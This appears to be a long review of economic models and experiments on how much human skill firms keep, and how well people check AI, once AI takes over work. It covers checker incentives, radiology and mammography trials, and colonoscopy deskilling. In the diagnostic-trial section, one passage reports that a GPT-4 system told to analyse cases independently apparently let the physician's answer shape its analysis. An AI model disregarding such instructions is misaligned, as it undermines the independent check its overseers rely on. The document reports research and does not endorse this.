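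The two models differ on how much human skill a firm maintains when its AI does better work but fails as often as before. In the version of Singh and colleagues' model without mobility, the firm maintains the same skill, while in Gan and Gan's model it maintains less. The results differ because the retained person has a different job in each model. Someone who is only a fallback contributes nothing while the system works, so they are just as valuable when the system does better work. If they also check the system's work, they become less valuable as that work improves. A firm that pays for its fallback out of the checking budget should therefore expect pressure to cut that budget when the tool improves.

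Gan and Gan's result requires the checker and the person to be substitutes, meaning that a better checker reduces the value of extra skill. In their model, this is true whenever people untrained in the task would catch at least half of the errors by using the checker. But some tools are more useful to experts, and improving such a tool could make skill more valuable. The model also takes the frequency and length of interruptions as given. If experienced staff can get a failed system running sooner, as seems likely in many plants, their skill is worth more than the model implies.

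### Long and short interruptions

How often a tool is available is a poor guide to how much skill a firm needs. Gan and Gan compare two cases in which a checker is out of action 20% of the time. In one, each period's outage is independent of the last, so interruptions last 1.25 periods on average. In the other, they last about eight periods.

With the intermediate checker and independent outages, the first unit of skill is worth 2.46 in the model's units whether or not the checker is working. When outages are long and infrequent, it is worth 4.38 during an outage but only 1.98 while the checker works, because an outage is less likely to start in the next period. A firm therefore has less reason to train staff before an outage and more reason to train them once one has begun.

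That would be harmless if training worked quickly. Suppose instead that a firm needs a skill level of 1 throughout an interruption, loses 10% of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the interruption begins. If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the new training takes effect. To still have 1 in the last of those periods, it must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372. At a loss of 15% per period, the rate in Gan and Gan's main illustration, it would need to start with about 1.63.

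The requirement is lower if trainees are already due to qualify during the interruption, or if staff get practice from doing the work by hand while the system is down. A promise to start training when the system fails does not reduce it. Skill here means the ability to detect errors, so employing 37% more people of the same ability may not meet the requirement.

### The price of a minimum standard

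A firm that minimises its average costs may perform very poorly during a rare interruption. It could instead set a minimum skill level, such as enough to detect 50% of errors without the checker. In Gan and Gan's illustration, this minimum adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the firm would keep that much skill anyway. With the strongest checker, it adds about 15% to the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors.

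Even so, when all the firms start with the same skill, the firm with the strongest checker and the minimum standard has less than half the costs of the firm with the weakest checker. It could pay for a decent fallback with a small part of what the better tool saves. A stricter minimum is more expensive, since detecting 90% of errors takes about 3.4 times as much skill as detecting 50%.

A minimum standard is practical because nobody has to estimate the chance of an interruption to set it. Nuclear regulators already use something similar when they require reactor operators to work a certain number of shifts each quarter, although shifts are easier to count than the skill they are meant to maintain. The minimum for human skill could be low or zero where a service can safely stop and wait, or has a second checker that will still work during an interruption.

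### Harm borne by others

In the analysis so far, the firm pays for all its failures. In practice, other people often bear much of the harm. If a payment processor goes down for a day, it loses a day's fees, but the shops that rely on it may lose a day's sales.

In the earlier example, the team costs $3 million a year and would save $60 million in an interruption. If the firm bears only 30% of that loss, the team would save it $18 million, which at a 5% yearly chance of interruption is worth $0.9 million a year. The firm would let the team go, even though the team pays for itself once customers' losses are counted. It would keep the team only if the yearly chance of an interruption were at least 17%.

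Gan and Gan also find that a firm keeps less skill when it bears less of the harm. With the intermediate checker, a firm that bears all the harm keeps enough skill to detect 50% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 23% for a firm that bears 30% of the harm. A firm never invests in skill if it bears less than about 3% of the harm, or 6% when outages are independent from one period to the next.

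Making firms liable for the harm they cause would correct this underinvestment but would not guarantee a strong fallback. The firm that detected only 21.5% of errors already bore all the harm. If the public wants a certain level of protection during every interruption, including rare ones, someone has to require firms to provide it.

A firm's use of AI can also harm people inside it. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who chooses how much a worker uses AI. In the model, skill settles at the worker's potential multiplied by the share of work done without AI, so an analyst who uses AI for half the work eventually falls to half their potential. Even a decision-maker who knows this may choose heavy use, because the gains come before the losses. Output then jumps when the firm adopts AI but later falls below its starting level.

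Caosun and Aral use the term *augmentation trap* for cases where a worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than if AI had never arrived. Workers who choose their own AI usage avoid the trap because they could always choose none. Workers can fall into it when a manager with a shorter horizon chooses for them. In one illustrative example, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 26%, while a worker planning a ten-year career would set it at 14%. The worker's skill settles at 75% of potential under the manager's choice and 86% under their own. After AI use stops, half of the lost skill returns in about 2.3 years, so a manager who leaves after three years may never have to deal with the shortage.

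The trap is about workers' welfare, and AI is always available in the model. Caosun and Aral therefore leave out the value of skill during an outage, which is the main reason to keep a fallback. Their results also depend on the assumption that using AI always erodes skill, though they acknowledge that someone who delegates routine coding might become better at designing systems or judging AI output.

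*The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the argument to an organisation whose managers see the savings on wages, while the organisation later bears the cost of being less adaptable. In every version of the model without apprenticeships, the saving as the manager would value it is more than ten times the measurable cost, so the cuts are not a mistake by the manager's own accounts. With a ratio that large, the cuts may also be worthwhile for the organisation, unless the unmeasured costs are very large.

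### When people and machines do different tasks

When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the others. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so a failure in any one task spoils the whole. Economists call this an O-ring technology, after the type of seal that failed on *Challenger*.

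Suppose a worker spends eight hours on four tasks, two hours on each, and gets each right 90% of the time. A job succeeds only if all four are right, so 66% of jobs succeed (0.9⁴). A machine then takes over two of the tasks and is right just as often as the worker was. The worker now has four hours for each of the other two. If the extra time raises the worker's accuracy to 95%, the share of jobs that succeed rises to 73%. Even if the machine got each of its tasks right only 86% of the time, the share would still be slightly higher than before.

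The improvement disappears if the firm uses the automation to halve the worker's hours, because each remaining task then gets two hours, as before, and the success rate goes back to 66%. An operation that wants fewer failures from partial automation may therefore have to give up some of the labour savings.

Because the tasks' success rates are multiplied together, careful human work also becomes more valuable as machines improve. In the example, raising the worker's accuracy from 90% to 95% on both tasks adds 7.5 percentage points to the overall success rate when the machine is 90% accurate on each of its tasks, and 9.1 points when it is 99% accurate. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can therefore raise workers' income, because the tasks people still do become bottlenecks.

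The opposite happens to a checker in Gan and Gan's model. In a claims office where software reads the forms and a person decides the disputed cases, better reading makes the person's decisions more valuable because fewer are wasted on misread forms. If the person's job is instead to reread the forms, better software makes them less valuable. Which of these jobs a firm gives its veterans therefore matters a great deal.

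Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes the return to automating others, so a firm may need to automate several at once to benefit. Experienced staff could therefore keep their jobs for years and then lose them suddenly, even if AI improves steadily throughout.

Their mechanism concerns time and does not by itself keep people in practice at the tasks they handed over, which they have to resume during an interruption. Spending more hours on disputed claims, for example, will not keep staff quick at reading forms.

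### Paying people to stay alert

Extra hours of checking help only if the checker pays attention. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that attention becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the *human-AI contracting paradox*. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their work. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of the paradox in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

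In these models, the employer cannot see how carefully someone checks, only whether the final results are right. Suppose a checker would need $1 per item to make up for the effort of checking carefully, and careful checking catches 80% of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong once in 100 items, careful checking raises the chance of a correct result by 0.8 percentage points. A bonus for each correct result must therefore be at least $125 to make the effort worthwhile. The employer pays it on nearly every item, because nearly every item would have been correct anyway. If the AI improves to one error in 1,000 items, the bonus must be at least $1,250.

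Yin and colleagues show that under any simple scheme of this kind, the required payment grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes can slow this growth, but if pay depends only on accuracy, the payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

Many reviewers look at documents even though nobody pays them $1,250 for each one. The models assume that checkers care only about pay and effort, so they leave out professional pride and the fear of being responsible for a disaster. They also assume that the employer can withhold pay but cannot impose fines. A fine of $125 for every missed error would give the same incentive as the bonus at much lower cost, but people might not accept a job on those terms. The models are useful for the direction they predict, which is that checking will tend to become less careful as the AI gets better if the contract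 and the people stay the same.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the AI's output. For example, an employer could plant an error in one item out of 50 and pay the checker $62.50 for each planted error corrected. Careful checking would then earn $1 per item on average, which covers the effort, however rarely the AI makes errors of its own. The checker would have to check every item because they cannot tell which errors are planted.

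The plan fails if checkers learn to recognise the planted errors, or if real errors differ in kind from the planted ones. The employer also has to know the right answer for every planted item and keep planted errors from reaching customers. But the plan gives the employer a running measure of how good its checkers are, which the firms in most of these models badly need.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms facing the paradox might also limit their use of AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It suggests choosing AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

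Under the break-even rule, a better AI leaves fewer routine failures for a checker to prevent and makes the checker's attention more expensive. Both changes favour fully automating routine work, but they do not reduce the loss from an interruption. A firm may therefore have good reason to stop paying for routine checking but still pay for fallback staff. Because many of those staff got their practice from checking, the firm would then have to pay for that practice separately.

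### Testing the models

None of these models has been fitted to data from real firms. Nobody has shown that firms with better tools choose to keep less skill, or that they have more or worse failures as a result. Studies have found weaker unaided performance among colonoscopists and pilots who work with automation, which is consistent with one step of the argument, but they do not show why performance weakened or how much skill employers meant to keep.

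Gan and Gan propose a study in which an employer introduces a checking tool to its teams in random order. Researchers would first measure the teams' unaided skill, record how much practice and training they get after the tool arrives, and then take the tool away and test them again. They could also assign extra training at random to see whether it prevents a decline in skill. Real outages of the tool would be less informative because the work may be unusually difficult at the same time.

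The study would have to be large. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a group with no new practice or training loses 0.37 units of skill in a period. The 200-case test described earlier has a standard error of about 0.8 in these units, more than twice the loss it is meant to detect.

Caosun and Aral suggest an experiment on managers. A firm would reward some managers for this quarter's output and others for results over several years, then compare how much AI each group's staff use and how much skill they lose. They also suggest using outages to compare people who rely heavily on AI with colleagues who do not. Testing the reversal that Singh and colleagues predict would require records of which workers get which tasks and who later leaves.

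Any of these studies could count against keeping a costly reserve of practised staff. If a few hours of training a month preserved employees' ability to work unaided, a firm could automate nearly all the routine work and still rely on them if the system failed.

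## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

In the economic models, the number of failures a checker prevents is an assumption. Experiments can measure it by comparing people, an AI and the two together on the same cases.

### What the experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which used older, non-generative AI. The *AutoAnalysis* meta-analysis (Vaccaro and colleagues, October 2026) drew on 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. AI agents found and read the papers. A model from another developer rechecked the figures from 30 of them and found no wrong averages or sample sizes.

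Both meta-analyses use *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations so that researchers can pool experiments with different scoring systems:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / S × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' average scores, S is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and N is the total number of participants. The last factor is a correction that matters only in small experiments. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points.

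| Comparison | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation: the pair against the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy: the pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. In both meta-analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. A g of 0.53 means the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people without it. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, so the move to generative AI does not seem to have changed the pattern.

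The 2026 synergy figure is less secure than the augmentation figure. It comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual ones. Any synergy figure also slightly understates the benefit of pairing people with AI, because it compares the pair with the better of two scores, and the better score is usually partly luck. The augmentation figure is also uncertain, because smaller experiments reported larger benefits. Journals may have been more willing to publish small experiments when the AI helped.

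Results also differed greatly between experiments, far more than chance would explain. An average over such varied tasks says little about any particular workplace.

### Who is better alone

Much of the variation in the 2024 meta-analysis depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Synergy was 0.46 when the person was better and −0.54 when the AI was better.

For a firm whose system already outperforms its staff, the relevant figure is −0.54, the effect of adding a person to the AI in experiments where the AI was better. Where people were better, the pair outperformed them by 0.46 and must have outperformed the AI by more. The overall average of −0.23 therefore combines tasks where a checker is well worth having with tasks where a checker does harm.

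Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Adding a person to the AI lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on the reviews and raised it by 17 on the birds.

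The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's. They did not test this, but it fits the result. If they are right, a person's judgement will probably lower the score on more tasks as AI improves. Peer-reviewed experiments lag behind the technology by a year or more, so this has probably already happened for some tasks.

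The 2026 meta-analysis found that people gained more from AI when the AI was the stronger of the two. However, this finding concerns augmentation (improvement over people working alone), and mainly means that a strong AI raises people's performance towards its own.

### Checking or dividing the work

In more than 95% of the 2024 results, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, much as a checker would. Only three experiments split the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether splitting the task produced a gain or a loss.

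Newer experiments support this arrangement more strongly. Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation and more synergy where people and AI divided the work, which is consistent with the O-ring model of divided tasks.

The evidence is still only suggestive, because the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. Their results on explanations show that such findings may not hold up. In 2024 they found no clear difference when the AI explained its answers, but in 2026 they found that explanations were associated with larger gains.

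In the 2024 meta-analysis, synergy also varied with the type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose from a set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The positive figure comes from only 34 results and could be chance. Most checking is a choice between accepting and rejecting, so it falls in the group where pairs did worse.

### Why short experiments miss rare failures

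The value of g depends on how much the participants differ from one another, so the same fall in errors gives a larger g in a uniform group than in a mixed one. Readers therefore cannot convert g into a number of outages or accidents.

Experiments are also too small to observe rare failures. Some in the 2024 meta-analysis measured accuracy on as few as 15 images. If 50 people each judge 20 outputs from a system that makes one error in 1,000, the experiment will contain about one error. Researchers therefore choose difficult cases or a weaker AI. Participants then see mistakes often enough to stay suspicious, whereas a checker who has seen none for a month may behave quite differently.

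This limitation could lead experiments to overstate how much checkers help, because participants are more alert than staff would be. It could also lead them to understate it, if the checker's main value is stopping a rare disaster that the experiments left out. The experiments also end with the AI still working, so they do not measure what people can do once it is withdrawn.

### Radiologists with an AI better than most of them

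*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

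The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but did not make those estimates more accurate on average. It also made the radiologists about 4% slower. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4%.

The average effect of the AI's predictions was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Predictions helped when they indicated with confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. They improved the performance of radiologists who were unsure and worsened that of radiologists who were already confident that the patient did not have the condition.

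Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update a probability:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before)

A perfect reasoner would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would count the AI's output as evidence only to the extent that it adds to their own reading. The radiologists' estimated values were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. The paper calls this *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias.

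Giving good advice too little weight would only shrink its benefit, so it cannot explain why advice sometimes did harm. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the chance at 50%. The AI then reports 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, the radiologist would treat it as further evidence for the condition and, at the estimated weights, move from 50% to about 59%. But the AI's lower figure is based on the same shadow, so the correct estimate may well be below 50%.

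The radiologists' assessments could have improved on the AI's predictions. The AI's accuracy in the experiment was 0.85, measured as the chance of ranking a patient with a condition above one without it. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own assessment would have reached 0.88. That gain is small for the cost of employing a radiologist, and the radiologists in the experiment did not achieve it.

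Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. For one lung condition, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is expensive enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. On these figures, a hospital has good reason to keep radiologists, but it should have them read the uncertain cases themselves instead of checking the AI on every case.

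Nobody in the experiment worked under such a policy. Radiologists who know that they receive only the difficult cases might read them differently. The participants also had no long period of feedback in which to learn when to trust the AI. The algorithm dates from 2019, and a newer one might make confident predictions in more cases or use the clinical history, either of which would leave the radiologist with less to add.

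### What experience adds

Most studies find that AI narrows the performance gap between experienced staff and novices, although experienced staff should outperform novices when both have AI if experience helps people catch its mistakes.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-service agents who received an AI assistant. Novices gained most, and the quality of the best agents' work fell slightly. An employer who looked only at the average improvement would miss that decline, which could matter if the best agents handle the complaints where mistakes are most expensive.

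The gap between trainees and experts also narrowed in colonoscopy. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors at an Austrian hospital before and after the hospital introduced a tool that highlights suspicious tissue. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. That share rose from 21.5% to 42.9% among trainees with fewer than 500 past examinations, and from 33.3% to 39.8% among experts with more than 2,000. With the tool, the difference between trainees and experts was well within what chance could produce.

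The study is too weak to show that trainees with the tool can replace experts. It had only 335 patients with the tool, and the comparison patients came from earlier years. Experts also did more of the planned removals of known growths. They found advanced adenomas in 20.5% of examinations, against 14.8% for the less experienced doctors, although this difference too could be due to chance or the choice of patients. If an AI mostly helps people find small growths, it could equalise the overall count while experts still find more of the dangerous ones.

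Experience may also be the wrong thing to measure. Agarwal and colleagues note that neither years of experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts how much a radiologist gains from AI. Martin (2026) reanalysed their data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* and looked at *calibration*, or how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 90% sure on average and right 90% of the time is well calibrated.

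Martin used all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had concentrated on two broad ones. On this wider set, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar calibration, since they had more room to improve, and better calibrated radiologists gained more than others with similar accuracy. Calibration one standard deviation better was associated with an extra gain of about 0.5 percentage points, which is as large as the average gain.

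The calibration result is plausible, because a person who knows when they are likely to be wrong also knows when to defer. But it is not very robust, since it loses statistical significance under two other measures of calibration and in a smaller subset of the radiologists. A firm choosing which staff to keep as checkers could still test calibration cheaply, by asking people how sure they are of each answer and comparing that with how often they are right.

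All these comparisons average results across cases, and the AI is right in most of them. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, almost all of the veterans' advantage came from cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Novices using AI could therefore match veterans' average score while remaining much worse at catching the AI's errors. Few experiments report separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

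### Physicians with a language model

In the trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians scored about the same with and without GPT-4, while the model alone scored far higher. Fully trained physicians had a median score of 75% without the model and 79% with it. Residents, who are still training, had medians of 74% and 76%. Seniority therefore made little difference on this test, but half of the participants had been in practice for three years or less, so the trial provides little evidence about veterans.

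Sánchez points out that the trial does not show the model was useless to physicians. The confidence interval, from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 8, rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. In a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, a task with no single right answer. Those who had GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

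A later trial shows that results depend heavily on how people use the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians the same cases that Goh and colleagues had used. Physicians in the earlier trial had an ordinary chatbot and decided what to ask it. This time, a customised version of GPT-4 produced its own assessment, compared it with the physician's and listed where the two agreed and disagreed. Some physicians saw the AI's assessment first, while others had to answer before seeing it.

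| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain or loss from adding the person to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, described by Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 |
| Bird photographs, described by Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 |
| Diagnosis with an ordinary chatbot, Goh and colleagues | 74% | 92% | 76% | −16 |
| Diagnosis, AI's opinion first, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | 85% | −2 |
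| Diagnosis, physician's opinion first, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | 82% | −5 |

(The abstract of the Everett trial gives 90% for the AI alone.) The structured procedure closed most of the gap between the physicians and the AI, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. But there was still no evidence that adding a physician improved on the AI's own answers. Years of experience again made no significant difference to the scores.

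When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and fell in 12. They were therefore reasonably good at recognising when the AI was right and they were wrong. A checker needs to recognise when the AI is wrong, and the trial did not measure that separately.

In the trial, the physician's answer also seemed to influence the AI's supposedly independent analysis. The trial's designers had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer but, judging by the transcripts, it did not always do so. A firm that wants two independent opinions should keep the person and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both have finished, since telling the AI to work independently may not be enough.

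### How strong the AI alone has become

In October 2026 Microsoft published results for a much newer diagnostic system, which works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests, as a doctor would. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. The system was right on 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47% for physicians.

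On these figures, if the physician's and the system's errors are independent, then in 100 of the difficult cases the physician would be right and the system wrong in about 6, while the system would be right and the physician wrong in about 53. Overruling the system on every disagreement would therefore make the results worse. The physician could improve them only by being very selective about when to intervene.

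The comparison is less fair to doctors than the headline suggests. The Korean news article *Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026) reports the technology site TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would give such difficult cases to specialists or a team, not generalists. A specialist might also be much better at spotting the system's errors. The cases were simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

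The simulation also returned accurate information for every query the system made. On a ward, someone has to notice that a patient is confused about their medication or that a sample came from the wrong person. Staff who notice such things contribute information the system lacks, as clinical history did in the X-ray experiment, so they may be useful even if they could never diagnose as accurately as the system.

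### A screening trial with fewer human readings

The strongest evidence from routine work comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

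Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read each mammogram with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the others. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Readers missed some of these cancers, and others grew after the scan. Interval cancers are a much better measure of failure than a score on test cases, because they show how missed findings affect patients.

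| Outcome | AI with one or two readers | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the reading workload was 44% lower in the AI group. If every scan in the comparison group was read twice, scans in the AI group averaged about 1.12 readings, so roughly one in eight still went to a second radiologist.

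### What non-inferiority means here

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the researchers would accept the AI method if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the rate under the standard method. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI method passed because the upper end of that interval is below 1.2.

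The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The 12% fall could easily be chance. The results are also compatible with a rate as much as 18% higher, or about one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women. A health service has to decide whether it could accept that risk to save radiologists' time.

Sensitivity improved by more than chance would readily explain, but the improvement needs careful interpretation. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. Yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening or later, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Chance may also account for part of the difference.

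Despite these reservations, the trial is good evidence that a screening service can remove most second readings without a large increase in missed cancers. It also suggests that having more experienced people look at each case does not always reduce failures. Both readers look at the same images, so their errors are likely to overlap, and software that directs both readers to the riskiest scans can make up for the second readings that are removed.

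The same result limits how far a service should cut its staff. If it cut its radiologists in proportion to the reduced workload and the software then failed, returning to double reading would require about 1.8 times its remaining reading capacity. The service could read each scan once or postpone some appointments during a short outage, but it would need a plan for a long one.

### What the remaining reader adds

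MASAI cannot show whether the last radiologist is necessary, because a person read every scan in both groups. The AI group's results would look the same whether the radiologists had caught 50 cancers the software rated low-risk or only two. The trial also changed both the number of readings and the marks on the images, so it does not show how well one radiologist would have done without the software.

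Answering the question would take another group in which software alone clears the low-risk scans. Researchers could then compare interval cancers between women whose low-risk scans went to one radiologist and women whose low-risk scans went to none. The trial would have to be very large because low-risk scans contain few cancers. Even with nearly 106,000 women, MASAI could rule out only increases in interval cancers of more than 18%.

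In such a trial, the radiologist could be worth keeping even if they found only a few more cancers, because reading a scan takes little time compared with treating a cancer found late. But the radiologist would also recall some healthy women for further tests, and the harm from those recalls would have to be weighed against the benefit of finding any additional cancers.

Records of radiologists using AI in ordinary work partly show what the human reader does. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. When the software found no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time. When it reported a clot, they rejected the finding in 30% of cases at first and in 12% by the second year.

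The fall could mean that radiologists had learned how reliable the software was, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish the two, because they do not show who was right. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, which would leave less time to question the software if the extra scans were added to their other work. Patient mortality did not change, but so few deaths depend on one disputed scan that a moderate loss of accuracy would probably not noticeably affect it.

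Radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting half of the clots that the software reported and others accepting nearly all of them. Both groups would count as human oversight in a safety report, yet they cannot be providing the same protection. To find out which group prevents more failures, the hospital would need experts to review a sample of scans, including some on which the radiologist and the software agreed.

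## Whether retained staff keep the skill to take over

The experiments do not show how well retained staff could do the job without automation after months or years of working with it, and few employers measure this. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where clinics routinely record what each doctor finds, and from aviation, where researchers can switch off the automation in a simulator.

### Experienced doctors in Poland

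At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. They were part of a trial that switched the tool on or off by date, so the same doctors used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

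The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier.

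With the AI tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was more than they found without it in the same months but less than they had found before the tool arrived, although the second difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have lost skill that the tool only partly made up for, or the patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas to find.

The mix of patients probably changed. Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for this. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that the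 heavier workload might have caused the fall. The figures support that explanation less than they appear to, because they leave out the screening examinations that the doctors had stopped doing. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study does not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can have a large effect on what they find.

Much of the fall also came from the five women among the 19 doctors. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. If all the doctors had kept up their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for about 26 of those. The women's earlier rate was unusually high, and such rates tend to fall back anyway. The study is too small to support many conclusions about individuals,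 and it does not show that every veteran loses six percentage points.

The study found no similar fall in detection of the most dangerous growths. The doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. But they found so few advanced adenomas that the study could not rule out a fall of nearly half in that rate.

Three months is also a short time for someone to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Osmani raised the possibility that the doctors had changed their habits instead. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who can rely on a tool to spot polyps practise spotting them less and turn their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They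 did not consider this harmful, provided that hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. A firm would find a changed habit easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the habit might persist after the system stops. The Polish doctors could see that the tool was off, but their detection rate was still lower.

In a published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two colleagues called it hypothesis-generating. Sánchez also treats it as an early signal. He searched for studies of unaided diagnosis after exposure to AI and relied on no others.

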